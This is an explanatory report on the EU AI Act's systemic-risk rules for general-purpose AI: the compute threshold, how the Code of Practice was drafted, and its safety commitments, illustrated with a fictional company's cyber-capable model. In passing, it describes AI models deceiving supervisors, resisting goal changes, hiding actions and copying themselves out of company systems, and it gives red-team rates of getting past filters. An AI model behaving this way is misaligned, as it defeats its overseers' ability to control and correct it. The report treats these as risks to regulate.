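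Training compute also combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure, and increasing either generally makes a model more capable. Two engineers with the same records should arrive at similar estimates, whereas they could disagree at length about whether a model's hacking skill "matches" a competitor's. However, the records come from the provider. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders in November 2026 to build the capacity to verify claims about compute.

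The Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) identified efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning as undermining the compute threshold.

Developers can achieve the same capabilities with less compute as their methods improve, for example through better algorithms or cleaner data. A fixed threshold then misclassifies models in both directions. A new model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can outperform older models above the threshold, which leaves its risk uncovered. Another model may pass the threshold despite being far behind the leaders, so its developer takes on duties even though the model adds little to the risk that already exists.

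In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the larger model but include the compute used to generate private training data, which can be small. Suppose the model with 400 billion parameters generates one trillion of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the model with 70 billion. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter and token, so this adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model's total rises from 6.3 × 10^24 to 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below the threshold, even if the model has acquired many of the larger one's abilities.

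In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score. The compute used to update the model counts towards the threshold, but the formula 6ND leaves it out if D covers only the original training text, so a developer near the threshold has to add it separately. A relatively small amount of this training can also make a model much more capable, so total compute may be a less reliable guide to a model's capability than it was in 2023.

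The threshold leaves out compute spent after training. Many models can solve harder problems if they reason for longer or try several solutions, which takes more compute each time someone uses them. The same trained model can therefore be more dangerous when its user has a large budget. Signatories of the Code take this compute into account when they assess a model's risks. But those assessments come after classification, so they don't cover a model that the threshold has missed.

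### How many providers the rules cover

When the Act was new, few companies had models above the threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that "a handful of companies" were developing systemic-risk models and called 10^25 FLOP an initial threshold.

In a July 2025 statement accompanying the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, the independent experts who chaired the chapter's drafting wrote that they had assumed "only about 5-15 providers" would be subject to the systemic-risk duties. They also warned that, by some estimates, hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months.

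These figures are not directly comparable, because one provider can have many models. The Commission also counts a model and any later versions its provider develops from the same main training run as one model. Hundreds of models could therefore come from far fewer providers, and there is no reliable public count of either. The chairs' concern remains valid, since they wrote the Code for companies at the frontier of AI development. A smaller company whose model is years behind could face the same duties, and the AI Office would have to divide its limited staff among more cases.

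The chairs proposed four remedies:

- raise or otherwise update the threshold
- create a fast and reliable way for providers to contest the presumption
- explore thresholds based on other factors, including capabilities
- announce enforcement priorities that limit the duties to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

Raising the threshold is the simplest of these options, but it would only reduce the number of models wrongly presumed to carry systemic risk. At 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would no longer cover the model with 400 billion parameters, but it would also miss any equally large model that turned out to be exceptionally capable. The Commission would then have to designate more models individually, which requires the technical knowledge that the threshold was meant to make less necessary.

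### Testing capabilities instead

A capability-based threshold would be closer to the legal definition. For example, it could cover any model that completes a certain share of realistic hacking tasks without human help. This would include a capable distilled model and exclude a large but mediocre one. The Act already permits such a threshold, since the Commission can add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act.

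Measurement is the main difficulty. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, found that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. If one company gives its model search tools and many attempts while another allows a single attempt without tools, regulators cannot tell from the scores which model is above a legal threshold. The law would have to prescribe the test conditions as well as the score.

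Providers would also have an incentive to test less thoroughly, since a low score would spare them the stricter duties. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the meaning of "frontier" already depends partly on providers' own criteria. She argues that providers should have to disclose how they decide when an evaluation is conclusive or when to stop testing. A capability threshold would give those choices direct legal consequences. The threshold would also become outdated, because a score that only the leading models reach today may be ordinary next year.

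Another option is to regulate developers rather than individual models, for example by covering every company that spends more than a certain amount on AI development. This would be harder to avoid through distillation, but it could cover companies that have no especially dangerous model.

Using compute and capability tests together would probably work better. The Commission can use compute to decide early which training runs to watch, then use tests to remove weak models from the category and identify strong ones below the threshold. Rebuttal and designation already allow this case by case, but common tests would make outcomes more predictable and reduce the Commission's dependence on evidence that each provider selects.

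### Attempts to change the threshold

In January 2025, before the rules applied, France asked the Commission to revise the threshold and the criteria by 2 August of that year, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the Bundestag's lobby register, called the existing threshold too blunt and recommended 10^26 FLOP.

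Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that by July, Germany was also pushing for a higher threshold. The two governments wanted to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher and one of the chairs of the Code's safety chapter, also supported a revision and a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the issue separate from its wider revision of digital law, which became the Omnibus.

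Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when this is needed for them to reflect the state of the art, but the Act sets no deadline and leaves the Commission to judge when a change is necessary. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from February 2026 listed the review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave the systemic-risk criteria a lower priority. Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

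The threshold appears to still be 10^25 FLOP in early December 2026. The consolidated law of 27 July, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, contains the original figure, and there is no public sign of a later delegated act. Even if the Commission had adopted one in the autumn, the period for objections might still be open. The July 2025 guidelines also appear unchanged, including the 10^23 threshold and the one-third rule.

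Enforcement therefore began under the old threshold. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, when the AI Office sent those requests on 24 August 2026, it expected providers to have checked whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. It also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their duties under Article 55.

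## How independent experts drafted the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers of models classified as carrying systemic risk to evaluate them and limit the risks, but it gives little guidance on how. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice. Nine outside experts led the drafting of its safety chapter between October 2024 and July 2025. They published three drafts and collected comments from companies, researchers and civil society.

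### Why the detail is in a code

Article 55 states the duties in four short points. If the Act also specified test methods and security measures, Parliament and the Council would have to vote on every change to them. The AI Omnibus took eight months from proposal to law, even with a deadline approaching. A code is easier to revise because the AI Office can organise an update without amending the Act. Harmonised standards could also have specified the methods and measures, but none existed. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) describes the Code as a possible bridge to such standards.

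The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) classes the Code as "co-regulatory". Legislators set the duty, and the companies that must fulfil it work out the details together with outside experts. The drafters can use knowledge that few officials have, such as how to bring out a model's full abilities in a test, but companies can also argue for easier rules.

### The drafters and the participants

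The AI Office selected thirteen chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise, experience and independence, which included having no financial interests. It also wanted a balance of genders and countries. One working group dealt with transparency and copyright, which concern all general-purpose models. The other three wrote the safety chapter, whose title page lists Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes most of their backgrounds.

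| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald, a professor in Austria who works on model evaluations | Marta Ziosi of the AI Governance Initiative in Oxford; Alexander Zacherl, an early member of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models |
| Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher and Turing Award winner | Daniel Privitera of the Berlin think tank KIRA, who works on AI risk management; Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-founder of the UK institute |
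| Governance risk mitigation | Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow with long experience in technology policy | Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford and lead author of the survey *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*; Markus Anderljung of GovAI |

Nearly 1,000 people took part in the wider process, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). They could answer surveys and attend working group meetings, but the chairs and vice-chairs decided what went into the text. ALLAI, a civil society organisation, reports in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) that its expert Catelijne Muller presented its views to the working groups several times. The chairs also held separate workshops with model providers and met member states and members of the European Parliament. The AI Office gave organisational support and legal advice.

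### From three drafts to the final text

The AI Office's first consultation closed in September 2024 with 427 submissions. Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the months in which the drafts appeared.

| Text | Published | Survey responses | Main commitments on systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | 354 | 17 |
| Second draft | December 2024 | 336 | 19 |
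| Third draft | March 2025 | Survey open until 30 March | 16 |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | None | 10 |

The drafters merged many commitments, so the burden did not necessarily fall as much as the number of commitments did. For example, the final text combines risk analysis and evidence collection, which were separate commitments in the second draft.

The drafters dropped the key performance indicators that their first two drafts had provided for. These were concrete signs that a provider was keeping a commitment. One proposed indicator was that outside researchers receive access to a released model within 30 days of asking. The third draft had no indicators, and the chairs told participants not to expect any in the final Code. They had concentrated on simplifying the text and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. This gave providers more flexibility, but the AI Office lost a set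 of measures that it could have checked with little dispute.

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code. The drafters missed it by ten weeks, so companies had only 23 days between publication and the start of their legal duties on 2 August.

### How the list of risks became shorter

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) listed six risks that every signatory would have to treat as systemic: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the automation of AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The final Code lists four.

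The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) reclassified automated AI research as an example of "loss of human oversight". The final Code's definition of loss of control includes models that autonomously create or improve other AI models, so signatories still have to consider automated AI research.

Discrimination was downgraded more sharply. The second draft still listed it among the five selected risks, but the final text mentions it only among the examples that providers draw on when they look for further risks. Providers must always assess loss of control, but they have to assess discrimination as a systemic risk only if they conclude that their model poses such a risk. The most likely reason is that the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a weak model can discriminate against job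 applicants as easily as a strong one.

Research also affected the list of risks. In the second draft, the chairs explained that they had considered whether major international reports recognised a risk, whether a model provider could assess it, and whether companies or scientists had already shown how to assess parts of it. This made it harder to include a risk that nobody knew how to measure. The measurement methods also came from research, and they changed little during the negotiations. Both the first draft and the final Code list human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help, and "model organisms", which are models in which researchers deliberately create a flaw so they can study it.

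The AI Office had a legal reservation about putting the list in the code. It noted in the second draft that "systemic risk" must mean the same for every provider, including those that do not sign it, so parts of the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines.

### How outside testing became conditional

The first draft would have committed signatories to ensuring "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a systemic-risk model. The AI Office or other qualified organisations could have done the testing. The drafters asked participants when such testing would be unnecessary or counterproductive.

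The answers conflicted. Providers objected that there were still few qualified evaluators, that the tests could be needless and costly, and that the rule could turn into a system of prior approval. Others wanted mandatory outside testing before every release. In the second draft, the chairs limited the commitment to two cases:

- the provider cannot show that its model adds no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market
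- the provider lacks the expertise or information to assess the risk itself.

Even then, a provider that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own tests and explain why. To address fears that outside assessment would amount to prior approval, the chairs required the results only at release and let providers reject the assessors' recommendations if they recorded the disagreement. Under this draft, a company with a much more capable model would usually have needed an outside assessment, but a negative result would not have blocked the release.

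Testing after release met little opposition in the first round, and the rules for it became more specific. Under the final text, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can also see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, where available. Signatories cannot normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, and they may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. Models are exempt if they are similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment.

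Other commitments became weaker. The first draft committed signatories to publishing their Frameworks and model reports, with sensitive parts removed. The final Code commits them to publishing only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The first draft also committed signatories to reporting near misses, in which a serious incident almost happened, but the second draft only encouraged this.

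### Providers' access and industry's objections

The second and third drafts list separate workshops for model providers but none for civil society groups, so large companies may have had privileged access to the drafters. The chairs had promised a process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible", and in the second draft they explained many of their changes and the feedback behind them. Those explanations confirm that providers' objections helped to narrow outside testing, but they do not show whether the workshops had more influence than the hundreds of survey responses, some of which also came from companies.

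The Commission did not treat the Code's closeness to industry as a fault. Executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the Code was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported that Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, who led the European Parliament's working group on AI, called the Code a compromise and a first level of protection but worried about how it would work in practice.

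Industry's main complaint was that the Code asked for more than the law does. On 18 July 2025, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the company would not sign. He cited legal uncertainty and "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

Meta had a point about the wording, since Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators or the publication of summaries. However, the article requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and the chairs based their approach to external assessment on Recital 114, which names independent external testing as one option. A company that considers a measure excessive can also propose another way to meet the same legal duty, but it needs the AI Office to accept the alternative.

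### The Code's legal effect and its signatories

The Commission and the AI Board assessed the Code after publication and confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Without that decision, a company could have followed every measure and still not known whether its supervisor considered that enough. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than other ways of demonstrating compliance would offer.

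The assessment did not give signatories immunity. The drafters stated in all three drafts that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. If a signatory adopts the required procedures but tests its model badly, the AI Office can still find a breach of the Act.

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first to sign by 1 August 2025. The Commission's current list is shorter:

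| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, ServiceNow, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, WRITER, LINAGORA, Pleias, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |

An earlier version of the European Commission's list had 28 full signatories. Eight small organisations, including Lawise and Humane Technology, are no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta has joined. The Commission gives no reason for the departures. None of the eight was a leading model developer, so the change matters little for systemic risk.

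xAI announced its partial signature on 31 July 2025 and considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). It has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's requirements in those areas. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the original list, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are still absent.

More companies have signed than apply the safety chapter. Its commitments concern only systemic-risk models, but the European Commission also lets companies sign the chapter if they have no such model and do not plan one. The leading developers' signatures matter most. In July 2025 the chairs cited models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of what the chapter covers, and all three companies have signed.

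### Whether an update has begun

When the Code appeared, the nine chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter published a joint statement on what the Commission should do next. They wanted a better test for systemic risk, more staff for the AI Office, and a procedure for keeping the chapter up to date. They suggested regular reviews, such as every two years, so that companies could plan for them. Independent experts and other stakeholders would take part, but the process could be lighter than the original nine months of drafting. They also wanted the AI Office to publish guidance on new developments between reviews and, in very rare cases, to be able to make emergency updates that take effect at once.

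A voluntary code would be hard to update in an emergency. The drafters noted in March 2025 that signatories would need to sign any update, so a company could refuse new commitments and keep to the old ones. An update could take effect immediately only if signatories had agreed to this in advance.

There is no public sign that a revision of the Code had begun by early December 2026. The working groups ended when the Code was published, according to an AI Office message reproduced by CEPIC, the picture industry association. If the Code is reviewed every two years, a review would be due in July 2027.

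The guidance has started to appear, however. The signatories set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, it discussed how to carry out existing measures on safety and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). In October the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Its detailed checklist restores, for that one commitment, some of the precision that the Code lost along with its performance indicators.

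The open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 argued that the latest models had acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities and that systemic risk had changed profoundly within the year. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories still asked for full enforcement of the existing Code, not a new one.

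## What the Code requires of the developers of the most capable models

The Code's safety chapter mainly sets out a procedure. A developer describes how it will judge systemic risk, applies that method to each new model, decides whether the risk is acceptable and explains its reasoning to the AI Office. Samwald and colleagues divided the procedure into ten commitments. The first eight range from writing down the method to assigning responsibility within the company. Commitment 9 covers serious incidents, and Commitment 10 covers records and publication.

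Much of what the Code requires predates it. Anthropic published the first company frontier AI safety policy in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The companies wrote these policies voluntarily and could change them without answering to a regulator. Signatories of the Code must send their policies to the AI Office and show how they applied them to each model.

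Suppose that Company A, a fictional signatory, trains a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The figures in this example are invented, but the model is realistic. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

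### The Framework

Under Commitment 1, Company A writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes its general method for all its systemic-risk models. The document must contain:

- the risk tiers or other criteria that the company uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable
- the safeguards it would need at each tier
- a forecast of when it will have a model above the highest tier that its models have reached so far
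- the points during development at which it runs quick extra tests, such as after a certain amount of training compute
- the people or bodies responsible for managing the risks
- any process through which governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed
- the procedure for updating the Framework.

The forecast can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. Company A might estimate a 60 per cent chance of reaching its next cyber tier within a year. The AI Office then has some warning, and can later compare the forecast with what happened.

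The main deadlines for the Framework and for the report on each model are as follows:

| What the signatory does | When |
|---|---|
| Confirms its Framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market |
| Gives the AI Office the unredacted Framework, or an update | Within five business days of confirming it |
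| Reviews the Framework | Every 12 months after placing the model on the market, or sooner if there are grounds to doubt that the Framework is adequate or that the company is following it |
| Gives the AI Office the Model Report | By the time it places the model on the market |
| Updates the report on its most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |

"Confirmed" means that the Framework has all the approvals the company's own rules require. The company must confirm it by the earlier of the two deadlines. If Company A notifies the Commission five months before release, it has four weeks to confirm the Framework, and the AI Office receives it nearly four months before the model comes out.

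In the yearly review, the company first checks whether its methods suit its current models and those it expects in the next 12 months. It then checks whether it has followed the Framework, records any lapses and their causes, and plans remedies if there is a risk of more. Anthropic did something similar before the Code existed. In October 2024, it reported on the page it keeps for its own policy (Anthropic, 2023) that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities.

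METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template based mainly on the Code, with placeholders for each company to fill in. METR warns that it may not fully meet the Code's requirements.

### Identifying the risks

Company A must complete a full assessment before it places the model on the market. It starts by identifying the risks under Commitment 2. Four of them are compulsory for every signatory:

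- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control:** for example, the model deceives the people supervising it or resists changes to its goals.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
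- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, for example through deception or personalised messages.

The company must also look for other risks that fit the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. It considers how quickly a harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it and what might cause it. The Code distinguishes what a model can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities) and what its situation allows (its affordances). Company A's model has the capability to find software flaws. A tendency to hide its actions from its supervisors would be a propensity, and access to the internet would be an affordance.

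*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticises the compulsory list for leaving out fundamental rights almost entirely, except in harmful manipulation. A signatory must still consider them in its wider search for systemic risks. But if it identifies a systemic risk to privacy, for example, it may use criteria other than measurable tiers when tiers are unsuitable, which it may not do for the four compulsory risks.

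For each risk, the company then develops scenarios of how the harm could happen. In one of Company A's scenarios, a criminal group with average programming skills uses the model to find an unknown flaw in software that many water utilities use for remote maintenance. The group writes a working attack with the model's help and disrupts dozens of utilities on the same day.

### Estimating the risk

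Commitment 3 requires the company to analyse each scenario. Company A breaks the attack into steps, such as finding the flaw, entering a network and disrupting the water supply, and estimates how much the model would help with each. It uses tests of the model and information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past attacks and interviews with experts. The model removes an important obstacle if earlier criminals failed mainly because they could not find new flaws, but makes less difference if they failed because utilities could switch to manual controls.

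The company then estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Suppose Company A estimates a 2 to 5 per cent chance of such an attack each year without safeguards, and damage of €200 million to €800 million per attack. Multiplying the two low figures together, and then the two high ones, gives an expected loss of €4 million to €40 million a year. The upper figure is ten times the lower one, and neither shows how bad the worst attack would be.

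The Code allows a company to describe a risk with a label such as "moderate" or "critical", or a combination such as "unlikely" and "high impact", instead of a number. Labels are reasonable when there is little data, but they make companies hard to compare, since one company's "moderate" may be another's "critical".

### Tiers, safety margins and the decision to proceed

Commitment 4 covers how the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each compulsory risk, the company defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Otherwise a company whose model had passed its highest tier would have no plan for further progress.

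Company A could use these tiers for cyber offence:

| Tier | Test result | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below the limits for tiers 2 and 3 | Training the model to refuse harmful requests; monitoring for misuse |
| 2 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in at least 30 per cent of tests on ordinary business software | Filters on requests and answers; full cyber abilities only for vetted security professionals; stronger protection against theft |
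| 3 | Completes at least 30 per cent of simulated attacks on well-defended networks without human help | No release until the company has shown that new safeguards work |

The model succeeds in 24 per cent of the software tests and 4 per cent of the network tests. Those scores alone would put it in tier 1, but the Code requires a safety margin to allow for errors in testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. Company A adds 10 percentage points, because its testers may have missed some of the model's abilities and users may give it better tools. The adjusted scores are 34 and 14 per cent, so the company treats the model as tier 2.

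OpenAI has taken a similar precaution. Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg that the company was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's main internal safety policy, the 2025 Preparedness Framework, requires the company to secure systems with "High" capability before deploying them.

A signatory may continue developing a model, release it or use it only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the signatory must take the necessary steps, such as withholding the model, restricting its use or withdrawing it from the market. It then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

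Company A finds that the cyber risk is not acceptable without the tier 2 safeguards. It installs the filters and has testers try to get round them. The Framework allows no more than 10 successes per 1,000 attempts, but the testers succeed 40 times. After the company improves the filters, the testers succeed 4 times. To allow for new methods of attack, Company A doubles that figure to 8, which is within the limit. It then repeats the wider assessment and decides to release the model with restricted cyber abilities.

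### Safeguards against misuse and theft

Under Commitment 5, safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them and suit the way the company releases the model. Company A can rely on filters because users reach the model through its servers. If it published the parameters for download, anyone could run the model without the filters and train it to stop refusing. The company would then have to find safeguards that survive such changes or keep the parameters private.

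The Code gives examples of safeguards but does not require a particular set. A company can remove dangerous material from the training data, give some users access before others, or provide tools that help potential victims defend themselves. Before the public release, Company A could let the makers of widely used software use the unrestricted model to search for flaws in their software.

Commitment 6 covers model theft. Someone who steals the parameters can use the model without the company's filters, so the company must decide which attackers its security has to stop. At a minimum, these include insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. The Code counts AI models among possible insiders, since a model could try to copy itself out of the company's systems.

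The required security measures are more specific than those against misuse. Where appropriate, companies encrypt stored parameters with at least 256-bit security. They also review access rights at least every six months and run models in isolated environments. A company may use a different measure if it achieves the same purpose.

The minimum does not mention attacks by states, but a company must also protect against any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do. Company A would find it hard to justify ignoring foreign intelligence services, because a model that finds unknown flaws would be valuable to them.

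Some models are exempt from parts of the chapter. Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. A model at least as safe as a suitable earlier one is exempt from outside evaluation, but this exemption applies to each risk separately. Company A's model might qualify for biological risk but not for cyber risk, where it is much more capable than its predecessors.

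The earlier model must normally have gone through the full assessment, but models released before the Code's publication in July 2025 are exempt from this requirement. A company may use one of them for comparison if it knows the model well enough and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. This avoids repeating old work, but the company may be comparing against a model that nobody has assessed by the Code's standards.

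### Model Reports

Commitment 7 requires a Model Report for each model, although one report can cover several closely related models. In its report, Company A describes the model, explains why it considers the risks acceptable, and lists the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. One condition might be a score above 20 per cent in the network tests, because adding the 10-point margin would then put the model in tier 3. The AI Office can use these conditions to check whether the company later acts in line with its own reasoning.

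The report also includes:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and an account of how the company obtained them
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities brought out as fully as possible
- the safeguards, their limitations and any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers
- plans for developing the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI systems in that work.

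For each relevant evaluation, the company must supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office can ask for more. The samples could reveal, for example, that the model failed a test because of a software error and not because the task was too hard.

Companies may redact the AI Office's copy of the report only on the basis of national security laws. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the company's reasons for proceeding and any developments that materially change the wider risk landscape. Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail.

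The company must update the report if something seriously undermines the report's reasoning. Suppose Company A plans to add a tool that lets the model work on one target for several days. It must repeat the assessment and update the report before offering the tool. If an outside researcher finds a new way round the filters, the company has a "reasonable" time to update the report. The company must also update reports on its most capable models at least every six months. This does not apply if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances are unchanged, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one.

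Under Commitment 10, companies also keep more detailed records for the AI Office, including their key decisions and why they chose particular methods. They must keep the technical documentation for at least ten years after release. In its public summaries, Company A would describe its safeguards in general terms but could leave out details that would help attackers.

### Who is responsible inside the company

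A company could write a careful Framework and still give the final decision to the manager with the most to gain from a quick release. Commitment 8 addresses this by distinguishing four responsibilities. The Code presumes that a company has divided them properly if it follows a structure like this:

| Responsibility | Task | Example at Company A |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | The board's risk committee |
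| Ownership | Manage the risks of the models and respond to serious incidents | The head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Help with risk management and check it | The chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the arrangements are adequate | The head of internal audit |

In this structure, the chief risk officer must not also run research or product development. Smaller companies can use a simpler arrangement. Any company may divide the work differently, but it then loses the presumption and has to show that its structure is suitable.

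The company must also provide the staff, money, information and computing power that these people need, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. Signs of this attitude include staff knowing how to raise concerns and managers not punishing people for reporting risks to the authorities.

The European Commission published a study of this commitment on 28 October 2026. The study concentrates on the division of responsibilities, where it found the greatest need for clarification. It interprets the text through its wording, its context and related law, and its purpose. It also applies the general EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, the latter meaning that a rule should be read so that it works in practice. The study then compares the commitment with good practice in other safety-critical industries and recommends what companies should do first.

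Reading the commitment by its purpose could change the result in borderline cases. If Company A's chief risk officer had no product duties but received a bonus for every on-time launch, the arrangement would fit the wording of the presumption but be harder to reconcile with the aim of independent monitoring. The study's recommendations are not legally binding, but they give the AI Office a reasoned standard for questioning such an arrangement.

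### How Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks compare

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep an internal safety policy and a separate document for legal requirements. Anthropic rewrote its internal policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026 and describes it as voluntary (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), earlier versions implied that the company would pause development or deployment if it could not keep risks acceptable, but version 3.0 dropped this language. The Code still requires Anthropic, as a signatory, not to proceed when it finds a model's risks unacceptable.

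The new policy is also narrower than the Code. Williams and Freund of GovAI note that it no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks and no longer mentions cyber operations, which earlier versions had kept under assessment. Company A could not meet the Code by copying Anthropic's policy, because the policy omits Company A's main risk.

Anthropic covers more of these risks in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet a Californian law. According to Anthropic's summary, the framework has tiers for cyber offence, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The summary does not mention harmful manipulation, which the Code also requires developers to cover, though Anthropic may cover it in what it sends to the AI Office.

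Anthropic's policy matches or exceeds the Code's reporting requirements in some respects. The company promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that includes its reasons for continuing development and deployment. The reports also cover models used only internally if they add significant risk. Under the Code, the AI Office receives similar information, but the public receives at most summaries.

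OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves both as the company's framework under Californian law and as the public summary of its Framework under the Code. OpenAI (2026) states that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the new document applies relevant parts of that framework to legal requirements.

Using one document for two laws can cause problems if the laws define risk differently. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI defines systemic risk as a foreseeable event that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The AI Act sets no such minimum and includes harm to fundamental rights and society. If Blockport's account is accurate, a campaign that manipulated an election without causing deaths or property damage would fall outside OpenAI's definition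 but could fall within the EU's.

### Companies as judges of their own risks

The main objection to the Code is that it lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Company A chose 30 per cent as the limit for tier 2. With a limit of 50 per cent, the same model would have stayed in tier 1, even with the safety margin, and needed no filters. The Code sets no common limit that would have prevented the company from choosing 50 per cent.

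A limit that looks strict may still be too weak. Company A accepts its filters because testers got past them in only 4 of 1,000 attempts. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, someone who tries 500 times has a probability of 1 − 0.996^500, or about 87 per cent, of succeeding at least once. The filters are adequate only if the company also detects and blocks people who keep trying, which the success rate per attempt does not measure.

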